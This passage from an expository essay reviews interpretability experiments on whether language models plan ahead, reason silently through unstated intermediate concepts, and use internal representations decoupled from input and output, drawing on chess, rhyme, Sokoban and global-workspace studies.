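Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, studied a relation between pairs of words. They gave language models an example, such as that the capital of France is Paris, and then asked for the capital of Poland. Partway through the network, the activity favoured "Poland" as the output. Certain layers then added a vector v, after which it favoured "Warsaw":

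activity favouring "Poland" + v ≈ activity favouring "Warsaw".

The researchers took v from this case and added it in others. Adding v tended to produce "Beijing" where the activity favoured "China" and "Mogadishu" where it favoured "Somalia". But according to Williams, v had no effect in 37 percent of cases, and often it moved the right capital up the ranking of possible next tokens without making it the output. The method failed less often on other tasks, such as putting verbs into the past tense.

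If the same vector v leads from many countries to their capitals, then "differs by v" mirrors the relation "has as its capital", and the network's processing responds to that difference. Williams thinks this hints at the evidence needed to show causal sensitivity. He also speculates about a fuller mechanism, in which the model computes the difference between its patterns for "France" and "Paris" and applies it to "Poland".

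The vector could also work as an instruction to name the capital, while other parts of the network supply the name. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) gives some support to this view. It reports adding a country-to-capital vector to GPT-J while the model continued ordinary sentences. The model mentioned Minsk when continuing a sentence about a visit to Belarus, and Ulaanbaatar when continuing one about Mongolia. The same vector served for both countries, so it can't have contained either name. On this view, the vector steers the output by specifying a task, and the experiment shows little about how the model arranges countries and capitals.

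Even if the vector worked every time, this would not establish decoupled use, because the content it helps produce, "Warsaw", is the next word the model outputs.

### The facts or the statistics of language

Even if researchers proved that a model's answers depend on the relations between its patterns for countries and capitals, those relations could match both the facts and the statistics of language, as with the colour words. The model's success may be due entirely to the match with language.

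Evidence that an internal state plays a causal role in a model's behaviour is compatible with that state representing either features of text or features of the wider world. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) argues that representations partly drive the behaviour of language models, and defends interventions as a way to study them. The argument requires that an internal state carry information the model can exploit, that exploiting it enable behaviour that holds up under small changes in conditions, and that the state play a causal role in the mechanism. Yetman is explicitly neutral on which of the two such states represent.

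The confound hardly arises for Othello-GPT. Vafa's measures rest on the Myhill-Nerode theorem about formal languages. Applied to Othello, the theorem implies that if positions with identical futures count as the same, then for any two different positions, some continuation is legal from one but not the other. A network that got every possible continuation right would therefore have to distinguish the same positions as the game does, so matching the move lists is equivalent to matching the game. Ordinary text matches the world less closely, because people repeat mistakes, leave facts out and mention some cities far more often than others.

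Williams's test compares the gains from fitting a layer's geometry more closely to the facts with the gains from fitting it more closely to the statistics of language. The test relies on cases where the facts and the statistics differ. Australia is useful because the two adjustments would change its pattern differently, whereas both would bring France's pattern closer to that of "Paris".

Take again a base model that has to predict "Canberra" in an official handbook and "Sydney" in a careless essay. With invented probabilities, and natural logarithms for the loss, the results might be:

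| Adjustment | "Canberra" in the handbook | "Sydney" in the essay | Average loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.51 | – |
| Closer to the facts | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Closer to the statistics of language | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.05 |

Here the adjustment towards the facts brings the larger gain, although the essay is wrong about Australia. We would expect this if the network starts from the true capital and then allows for the kind of writer, since this works better from an accurate starting point. If the network relied only on which words go together, the adjustment towards the statistics of language should bring the larger gain. The result for the same structure could differ in a model trained on human ratings, where answers are judged by whether they are true.

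Williams sees Chen's experiment as a step towards this test, but it falls short in two ways. It changed only how well the models' internal structures matched real locations, so there was no gain from a competing change to compare. It also scored the models on whether they named the right country, although they had learned only to predict text.

The full test would be hard to run. If a model is already close to its best, neither adjustment will help much, so researchers would have to weaken each match instead and see which change reduces performance more. The adjustments would also have to be of comparable size. Finally, a model can use a map badly, like Yetman's traveller, who reliably fails because he holds the map the wrong way round. A more accurate map would not help this traveller, so a test that looks only for gains could miss that the map was in use.

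The most serious difficulty is deciding what counts as the statistics of language. "Sydney" may appear with "Australia" more often than "Canberra" does overall, but most writers probably put "Canberra" after "the capital of Australia is". A structure that matched this narrower pattern would agree with the facts almost everywhere, so ruling out simple co-occurrence would not rule out this explanation. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* raises a similar problem for probes that seem to detect truth, since they may be detecting what experts widely believe.

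Researchers can limit the problem by choosing the rival statistic before the experiment. Otherwise a sceptic could keep proposing richer statistics until one fitted the results. But richer statistics help the sceptic less, because a pattern of word use that pairs every country with its true capital, even when people rarely mention that city, is very hard to tell apart from a record of the facts.

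## Experiments on planning ahead inside the network

Othello-GPT's board and the Manhattan network's position record how things stand after the latest move. A plan concerns a move or word that the network has yet to produce, so it is a better candidate for decoupled use. But researchers use the word "planning" for at least three different things:

- Readable future. An observer can predict a later word or move from the network's present activity.
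- Latent planning. The network represents a later word or move, and this representation shapes both that item and what the network produces before it.
- Search. The network works out where several options would lead, compares them and chooses one.

Predicting a model's later output from its internal activations is only weak evidence that the model plans. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, imagine a model that only ever outputs the even numbers in order. A probe could probably predict its output many tokens ahead, but counting in twos takes no planning. To establish latent planning, researchers have to change the representation of the later item and test whether the earlier output changes too. Even that change would not establish search, because the network might use the first word that fits without evaluating any others.

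### Looking ahead on a chessboard

Some of the best early evidence of planning inside a network came from chess. The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. It chooses a move in a single forward pass and still reaches a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. The network is a transformer that treats the 64 squares much as a language model treats tokens, so each square has its own activity vector.

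The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black can only take it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should matter while it is still choosing the move to g6. To test this, they made a small change to each position that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker version's. They then copied Leela's internal activity on the changed position into its processing of the original, one square at a time.

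Copying the activity for the square of the third move (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50 percent into 13 percent. Copying the activity for the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's square and the square the researchers had changed, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average. The researchers also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Cutting this one link reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, and had a much larger effect than cutting the head's 4,095 other links together.

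Leela passes the working test on these puzzles. The third move is in neither the position the network receives nor the move it outputs, but the network combines information about the third move with information about the first, and the result changes which move it chooses. The decoupling is partial because the network's input includes the current board throughout.

The result doesn't carry over easily to language models. Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that were likely to need look-ahead, and this version of Leela learned by imitating the results of an earlier version's explicit search. Looking ahead also doesn't guarantee a good move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles whose solutions Leela "forgets" and attributes such failures to learned preferences that override the look-ahead.

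### Preparation or by-product

Text prediction can train a network to prepare for later tokens, even though the error at each position depends only on the next token. Later positions retrieve activity from earlier ones, so an error at the fortieth token can also change how the network learns to process the tenth. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguished two ways activity at the tenth token could help at the fortieth. In "pre-caching", the network computes something at the tenth token because it will be useful later, even if it doesn't help predict the next token. With "breadcrumbs", whatever helps predict the next token also happens to help later.

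They separated the two by changing the training. Let ℓⱼ be the error at position j and θᵢ the weights as the network uses them at position i. Ordinary training adjusts the weights using the sum of

∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ for all j ≥ i,

whereas their "myopic" training keeps only the terms in which j = i. A myopic network can still retrieve earlier activity, but its training never rewards it for preparing that activity.

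In an artificial task, a small two-layer network received a series of random numbers and sometimes had to multiply each of the previous ten by ten, take the sine of each result, and output the sum. It could do this well only by computing each sine as the number arrived and storing it. Ordinary training produced a network that did this. The myopic network did only a little better than always answering zero.

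The result was different on ordinary text. A small GPT-2 model reached an average loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that could not use earlier positions reached only 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94 percent of the benefit of using earlier positions. The gap between ordinary and myopic training widened in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, so the largest seemed to prepare for later tokens to some extent.

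*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) later tested the features of Gemma 2, a language model from Google. The more a feature appeared to result from pre-caching, the less it tended to help a probe predict later tokens. This also favours the breadcrumbs explanation, and it means that the information a probe uses to predict later tokens can be mostly a by-product of predicting the next word.

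The stored sines technically pass the working test for decoupled use, because they are neither in the input nor in the immediate output, the network adds them together, and later answers depend on them. Yet each sine is a function of a number that has already arrived, so storing it only saves an intermediate result. The network has prepared for a later output without representing what that output will be. Evidently, a structure can pass the test without being a plan. The test can't be applied to the GPT-2 result, because a difference in loss doesn't identify any particular content.

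### The rabbit at the end of the line

Rhyme makes it easier to say what a plan would contain. A poet can choose the rhyming word first and write towards it, which avoids the risk of improvising each word and finding at the end that no rhyme fits the sentence.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had decomposed the model's activity into features, patterns that each respond, as far as possible, to a single concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline token, before the model had written any of the second line.

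Suppressing the "rabbit" feature led the model to write "His hunger was a powerful habit", without the rabbit or the comparison introduced by "like". Tracing the causes of "like" in the original line showed that the "rabbit" features had promoted features for making comparisons, so the planned word had influenced a word that came before it.

Next, they injected features for words that the model had no reason to choose. After a first line that ended in "light", injecting "green" led the model to write about a meadow's "verdant green", which doesn't rhyme. Across 25 poems, the model ended the line with the injected word in 70 percent of cases. In the carrot poem, the injection had an effect only at the newline.

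The "rabbit" representation passes the working test. It satisfies the first part because, when it forms, the word is not in the text and the next token is "His". The model uses it together with the line so far to choose a construction, which changes both the middle of the line and its end. The representation may also carry some of the word's meaning as well as its spelling, since in one poem injecting "rabbit" produced a line ending in "a timid hare".

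The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may have written the others without planning, or the method may have missed the features. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) add in *What's the plan?* that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, so outsiders can't reproduce it. This is why both their study and Hanna and Ameisen's used open models.

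### Why two studies of the same question disagree

*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, a 2025 workshop paper that Hanna and Ameisen later expanded, sets a demanding standard for latent planning. A representation must cause the model both to produce a particular later word or concept and to produce a context that leads to it. For example, a model completing "The capital of Texas" might already represent "Austin", and removing this representation might stop it from naming Austin later. But the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation doesn't shape the context before "Austin" and doesn't count as planning.

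The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word, so it offers a simple test of planning ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" if it is going to write "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The smallest always predicted "a", the more common article, while the largest correctly predicted "an" more than 80 percent of the time. The largest model had features for "accountant" that promoted "an", and removing them made "an" less likely. In models that had wrongly predicted "a", multiplying the activity of such features by five made "an" much more likely.

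The "accountant" feature promotes "an" largely through other features, including ones that promote a particular article. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened it while holding the model's other features fixed, the effect became much weaker. This is evidence against the explanation that the feature simply resembles the output direction for "an", with no intermediate step. They add that the models also match "is" or "are" to a number they have yet to write. It is much less plausible there that the model treats the words as a single unit, as it might with "an accountant".

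"Accountant" passes the working test, as "Shibuya" would in the question about the statue, because it appears in neither the input nor the next token, and the model uses it to work out that token. However, this example involves planning only one word ahead.

The same models planned much less when writing couplets. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for rhyming without intervention. But the altered second lines led up to the new rhyme no better than the original lines had. The ending usually had little influence on how the model began the second line. Features that signal the approaching end of a line then caused the model to retrieve the needed sound from the first line.

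Maar and colleagues reached a more generous conclusion after testing 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, Qwen-3 models among them. For each pair of rhymes, they averaged a model's activity at the ends of lines with each rhyme, took the difference and added a multiple of it at one token:

new activity = old activity + 1.5 × (average for "-ain" lines − average for "-ick" lines).

One couplet began with a house of "sturdy, reddish brick", and the model continued "And stood for years, enduring every trick". After the addition, the model wrote that the house endured "sun and rain" instead.

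Maar and colleagues tested whether the second line led up to its rhyme by deleting the first line and the last word, then asking the model to finish what remained. If the line "And stood for years, enduring every" had been written to lead up to an "-ick" word, a model should complete it with one more often than chance, even with no sign that it came from a poem. Every model did better than chance. Lines written under the intervention also led to their new rhymes about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs. The team concluded that this kind of planning is universal and already present in models with a billion parameters.

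| | Hanna and Ameisen | Maar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the model must represent | A particular later word or concept | Some property of the later word, such as its rhyme |
| Intervention | Weaken and strengthen separate features | Add one averaged vector at one token |
| Test of the words before the rhyme | Does the altered line lead to the new rhyme better than the original line would? | Does the line lead to its rhyme more often than chance, once the first line is gone? |
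| Finding on couplets | The rhyme changes, but the line hardly adapts to it | The rhyme changes and the line adapts, less so in small models |

Both studies require a plan for the last word to affect the words before it, so they differ less in their definitions of planning than in how they test those earlier words. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, so its rhyme kept influencing the last word, which could hide a modest adaptation in the words between. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so their test can detect smaller effects. Hanna and Ameisen also say that the features they changed cover only part of what the models represent about rhyme, so changing them may have only part of the effect.

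The averaged vector has the opposite weakness, because it may change too much. Maar and colleagues also asked questions whose answers were nouns, and found that pushing a model from "eye" towards "heart" made "an" less common and "a" more common in all 23 models. But every question that leads to "eye" also leads to "an". The average may therefore include a tendency to write "an", which could change the article even if the model didn't use the noun to choose it. Hanna and Ameisen addressed a similar worry by holding other features fixed, and the averaged vectors need a comparable check.

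The examples suggest that the two groups may be seeing much the same thing. In the brick couplet, "And stood for years, enduring" stays the same and only the last few words change. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced most of the effect to two attention heads that usually matter only towards the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found a few features in the larger models that set up short phrases such as "in the night". Maar and colleagues describe this as planning, while Hanna and Ameisen describe it as a lack of long-range planning. Maar and colleagues also found that planning is weaker in small models, which they regard as consistent with Hanna and Ameisen's findings.

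### Where the model keeps the rhyme

Most of the couplet interventions in these open models do not clearly meet the first part of the working test, because a model that has read "brick" already has the sound "-ick" in its input. Changing its activity at "brick" may do little more than make it continue as if someone had edited the word to "pain". Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme in every model by intervening at the last word of the first line, but intervening at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

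*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) examined this difference in three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the newline predicted the coming rhyme well. Ma and Rui then replaced the activity at the newline with activity from a poem that had a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B produced the other poem's rhyme up to 63 percent of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect at the newline but was highly effective at the last word of the first line. Those two models had the rhyme information at the newline but still relied on the information at that word.

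Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B are therefore good examples of networks that contain readable information about upcoming text but don't use it. Gemma-3-27B does use the information at the newline, and Ma and Rui found that five attention heads carry most of it there. But their intervention shows only that the model had copied a sound from one position to another. Gemma would pass the first part of the test if they showed that it uses the newline to carry a particular word it has yet to write, as Claude did with "rabbit".

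### A plan or a delayed reflex

The argument that a planned rhyme counts as partial decoupling rests on a comparison with satellite navigation. Claude wrote "like" because of a word it would reach three words later, much as a driver changes lane for a turn still out of sight. New input can also correct the plan, as it can correct a driver's route, because the model receives each word it writes.

A sceptic could object that the model is like the mallow, whose leaves turn overnight to face the coming sunrise. The end of the first line might set up a disposition that stays inactive until the second line is nearly over and then produces a rhyme. This fairly describes what Hanna and Ameisen found in most Qwen-3 couplets. The model only has to detect that the second line is ending and retrieve a sound, and the earlier words in that line need not depend on the sound.

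The reflex explanation fits the Claude experiments less well, because Claude chose different words to reach different endings. The "green" injection is especially strong evidence against it. Few poems in the training data can have followed "light" with a line that had to end in "green", so a reflex that only linked one rhyme to another would have no suitable line ready. The sceptic can reply that the model learned a separate habit for each word, such as putting "like a" before animals, and that the injection triggered one of these habits. Such habits would still use the content of the representation, as the working test requires, but they would not show that the model had considered whether its plan was good.

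A better test would let the model plan to end the line with "rabbit", then insert a few words partway through that make "rabbit" no longer fit. Researchers could then see whether the model changes the ending or finds another way to lead up to "rabbit". If the apparent plan were only a delayed reflex, the model would write "rabbit" even where it made no sense.

Training may affect which of the two a model learns. During ordinary text-prediction training, a network never has to continue from its own mistakes, so Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs would create more pressure to plan. Maar and colleagues found that post-trained models generally scored higher on their measures than base models, but didn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

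### Do networks compare alternatives?

"Rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the newline, and suppressing "rabbit" made "habit" more likely. This shows that Claude had more than one candidate available, but not that it worked out how a line ending in each would read and chose the better one.

Jenner and colleagues say they did not test whether Leela compares lines of play. Cruz (2025) studied the same network in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how far it looks depends heavily on the position. He also reports evidence that it considers several sequences of moves.

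The most detailed evidence of comparison comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studied a network trained to play the game by reinforcement learning. The network's internal plan influenced its moves and could be used to predict them about 50 steps in advance.

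In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how the network builds this plan. Parts of its activity form a grid that matches the puzzle, and high activity on a square means that a box there will move in a certain direction. The network extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a path meets a wall, negative activity spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, which lets another path develop.

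In one puzzle, two equally good paths led from a box to a target. Both were active in the network at first, then the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections responsible for this suppression, both paths stayed active. The network therefore represents several paths at once, discards those that hit obstacles and selects one of the rest. Its method is rather crude, since it seems to favour short paths only because they connect to the target sooner. Still, the network satisfies every part of the working test and uses the plan to act in the game. However, it is a small recurrent network built for grids, not a language model.

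Evidence from transformers trained to produce sequences is weaker. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to find a path between two points in a graph. Each problem had two correct paths and one incorrect path. They compressed the model's activity before its answer into a simple code, then measured how much this code revealed about the correct path the model did not choose. On short problems, the code revealed about 7.6 times as much about this path as about the incorrect one. On longer problems, it revealed about 1.5 times as much.

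The unused path was partly readable, but the researchers did not intervene to test whether it affected the choice. A model that marked every connection leading to the goal would also leave traces of both correct paths, without comparing them.

Search within one forward pass also takes several steps of computation, which models don't reliably learn in training. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) found that language models can discover deeper planning strategies than earlier work suggested. The models still fell well short of small transformers trained on a mixture of shallow and deep problems, which can plan at least 15 steps ahead in a single pass. The architecture evidently allows such planning, so the language models fall short because of what they learn.

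## Experiments on multistep reasoning, silent and written

Comparing several lines of play in one forward pass is harder than working out a single unstated fact and using it to find another. A model that answers the question about Hachikō's statue may have to go from the dog to Shibuya and from Shibuya to a railway line. Its reasoning is silent if it never writes "Shibuya". If it writes the name and reads it back, it is less clear whether anything inside the network stands in for what is absent.

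### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The Anthropic team that in 2025 found Claude 3.5 Haiku planning a rhyme also gave the model the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model continued with "Austin". It might have inferred that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieved the capital of Texas. Or it might have learned a direct association, since "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin" often occur near one another.

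The team found signs of both. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". Another path led directly from Dallas to the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Features for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople", although the replacement features had to be activated more strongly for places that weren't American states.

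The model's representation of Texas passes the working test for decoupled use. "Texas" is neither mentioned in the text nor the next token, the model combines the representation with the request for a capital, and replacing it changes the answer to match the replacement. A direct association between Dallas and Austin can't explain the answer "Sacramento", because the text still mentioned Dallas.

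Newer models can do more multistep reasoning silently. At the start of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported tests in which models had to answer immediately, without writing any steps. Gemini 3 Pro got 60 percent of two-step questions and 34 percent of three-step questions right, while the much older GPT-4 got about 10 percent of the two-step questions right. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions.

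### The Jacobian lens

The Dallas experiment relied on a large dictionary of features, which the researchers had to train and then interpret. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a tool that requires less work, the Jacobian lens, which labels patterns of activity with words from the model's own vocabulary. It identifies the words that a pattern makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text.

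The calculation starts with the activity vector h at layer ℓ and position t. A tiny change to this vector changes the vectors in the final layer, both at the same position and at later ones. The table of these rates of change is a Jacobian. The researchers averaged it over many positions in 1,000 texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t.

To read the activity at layer ℓ, they multiply it by this average and then convert the result into token scores, as the model does after its last layer:

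lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

Here "norm" rescales the vector, W_U holds the weights that give each token a score, and softmax turns the scores into proportions. The tokens with the highest scores are the readout.

Averaging across texts separates a pattern's general effect on what the model says from its effect in one context. A pattern for spiders makes "8" more likely in a question about legs but not in most other texts, so the average should mainly pick out "spider".

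The lens assigns each token a pattern at each layer. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 of these patterns are typically active at once and together account for at most a tenth of the variation in activity. Gurnee and colleagues compare them to a global workspace, which some neuroscientists think makes a small part of the brain's information available to many processes at once.

The lens also works on small open models. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, applies it to a 34-layer, 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 as the model processes "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" is the top word at layers 22 to 24, and words such as "legs" and "claws" follow at layer 25. This is only a readout, so it doesn't establish that Gemma uses the concept of spiders.

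### Swapping the intermediate concept

Gurnee and colleagues tested for use by exchanging two patterns. For the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", they measured how much of the activity lay along the patterns for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two amounts:

new activity = old activity + V(swapped amounts − original amounts),

where V contains the two patterns. If the activity had 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", it would have 1 and 5 afterwards, with everything else unchanged. Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6.

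The swap was tested on 50 two-step questions, with each replacement chosen at random from the same category. It made the answer that matched the replacement the most likely one 70 percent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Neel Nanda, who had worked on Othello-GPT's board representation, considers a rival explanation in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The pattern for "Paris" might be roughly the pattern for "France" plus a general direction for capitals. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne could then add "something French" to "a capital" in parallel, without first identifying the country. Swapping France for China would change the answer even without that intermediate step. "Texas" and "Austin"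 might be related in the same way.

On this explanation, swapping the answer should work about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, and at the same layers. In Sonnet 4.5, swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17 percent. Nanda finds this persuasive. But when his team repeated the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer always worked better. He suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and involved pairs like France and Paris. The team also failed to reproduce the results on arithmetic and poetry, possibly because the model was weaker or because they made errors. The best evidence that a model takes two silent steps in order therefore comes from Claude.

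Some of that evidence comes from arithmetic. When Opus 4.5 was given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers. Interventions that didn't use the lens confirmed that these layers mattered in that order. Neither 21 nor 42 appears in the prompt or the answer, and the network operates on each to get the next number.

The arithmetic also looks less like a chain of associations than the spider example does. Millière and Buckner discuss Nicholas Shea's distinction between computations that depend on their particular contents and procedures that work whatever the contents are. A model can go from "spider" to "8" by an association that holds only for spiders. It could double 21 by a general procedure, although it may have memorised many small sums.

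A further experiment tested whether different processes use the same pattern. The researchers replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" while the model completed sentences about the country's capital, language and continent, and each time it gave the answer for China. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) argues that if Claude kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, one edit could have changed at most one answer. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, however, the swap succeeded only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. Failures were most common where the original concept was only weakly present in the readout, which suggests that the model was using some other pattern in those cases.

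The patterns found by the lens also affect the model's answers far more than their size would suggest. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers recorded the activity shared by questions about the same unstated concept. About 10 to 15 percent of the variation in this activity lay along the lens's patterns, but swapping that part changed the answer in 61 percent of trials. Swapping the rest changed the answer in 28 percent of trials, and in 6 percent when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the lens's patterns at later layers.

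### Keeping something in mind while writing something else

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude models can write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Lindsey compared the models' internal activity during the sentence with a pattern for that word. The pattern was present when the models were told to think about the word. It was weaker, but still above its normal level, when they were told not to. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had a similar effect to telling the models to think about it. The basic result held for every model tested, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1.

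"Aquariums" fails the first part of the working test because the instruction contains the word. The model may only be retrieving the word from the instruction.

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 instructions that did not name the target concepts. They told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" at a range of layers, then the rest of the word in the last few layers. When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". Without such instructions, the target concepts almost never appeared.

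"Seven" is in neither the text nor the next token, and the order of the readouts suggests that the model computed it from "nine". But the model copied the same sentence whatever the result was, so this experiment fails the third part of the test. Asking for the answer after the sentence wouldn't be enough, because the model could look back at the sum and recompute it. Researchers would have to change "seven" to "eight" during the copying and see whether the model later answered "eight".

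Another of Lindsey's experiments shows that a model's earlier activity can affect its later behaviour even when the text stays the same. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply. When asked about the word, the model called it an accident. When Lindsey also inserted a pattern for bread into the activity before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. The text was identical in both cases, so the difference must have come from activity that the model retrieved. This shows that a model can use a stored state in this way, though Lindsey had inserted that state.

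Models have imperfect control over such states. Gurnee and colleagues told a base model and a post-trained model not to think about each of 40 concepts while copying a sentence. The concept nearly always appeared in the readouts anyway. "Damn" also appeared in 82 percent of the post-trained model's trials, compared with 30 percent of the base model's. The researchers suggest that post-training taught the model to monitor itself, but they haven't shown that failing to suppress the concept, rather than the instruction alone, caused "damn" to appear.

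### What survives when the workspace is suppressed

If these patterns carry silent reasoning, suppressing them should harm reasoning more than it harms ordinary text prediction. Gurnee and colleagues first tested this with a single concept. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage that never named its language, then swapped the patterns for "Spanish" and "French" while the model processed the question that followed.

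| Task | Normal output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

The results were similar across eight passages. "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often in every task, so anyone relying on readouts would have concluded that the model used it in all of them. The model evidently uses other information about the language to keep writing.

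Line length gives an even clearer case of decoupled use. A model that continues a passage with regular line breaks has to track how many characters each line contains. While it did so, no numbers appeared in the readouts, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the next line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, the model answered "46", or "65" after the swap. When they asked only for the number's first letter, it answered "F", or "S" after the swap, so it used a number that appeared in neither the prompt nor its answer.

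The team then suppressed the ten most active patterns at every position across a band of layers. They spared any token among the model's ten most likely outputs, so that they weren't just preventing it from giving its answer. Accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero with suppression over the widest band. The model remained fluent and did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a passage. Its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those Haiku 4.5 produced with nothing suppressed.

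Performance on trivia questions also fell, which doesn't fit a simple division between reasoning and recall. Gurnee and colleagues admit that they can't predict which tasks will need these patterns. They suggest defining "automatic" tasks as those that don't need them, but then the finding that the model can still do automatic tasks when the patterns are suppressed would be true by definition. The Spanish and line-length experiments avoid this problem because they compare different uses of the same fact.

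Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, describe the workspace in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* as "detached from immediate input-output contingencies". They regard the parallels with the brain as a landmark in the study of consciousness, but they also say that transformers process information only "in a reactive mode", because they lack the self-sustaining activity of a resting brain. Both descriptions can be true. For example, the count of 46 characters is decoupled from the next word, but the model computes it only in response to a text that requires it.

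Dehaene and Naccache also proposed a test based on conditioning. Animals can learn to link two overlapping stimuli without being aware of the link, but Dehaene and Naccache hold that awareness is necessary when a gap of a second or two separates the stimuli. Lindsey suggested a version for Claude that uses sequences of words in which the first word determines the last, with a variable number of irrelevant words between them. In preliminary results, suppressing the workspace harmed predictions across longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent.

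This only loosely tests whether Claude can represent something absent, because Claude can still retrieve activity from the first word however many words follow it. For the animal, the first stimulus is gone by the time the second arrives. The result suggests that long-range retrieval relies on the workspace. A strict test would require blocking retrieval from the first word's position during the gap.

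Gurnee and colleagues study what philosophers call access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning and report. They take no position on whether Claude experiences anything, so their results wouldn't meet Krakauer's demand for conscious deliberation.

### Single concepts or a map?

"Texas", "spider", the intermediate sums and the line length all pass the working test, but none of them has to be part of a map. As with the Manhattan swaps, replacing one concept with another doesn't show that the network uses the relations between the two concepts' patterns.

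The lens isn't well suited to finding such relations. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that it treats the workspace as a "bag of concepts". A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model connects them. The lens also has a pattern only for concepts that a single token can name, and the researchers can't make sense of some of its readouts. In the external commentary, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors suggest that the model's real workspace might contain separate patterns for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on. The lens would list both as "dog". They also think no one has shown that the accessible patterns form one connected system, since each might become accessible by its own route.

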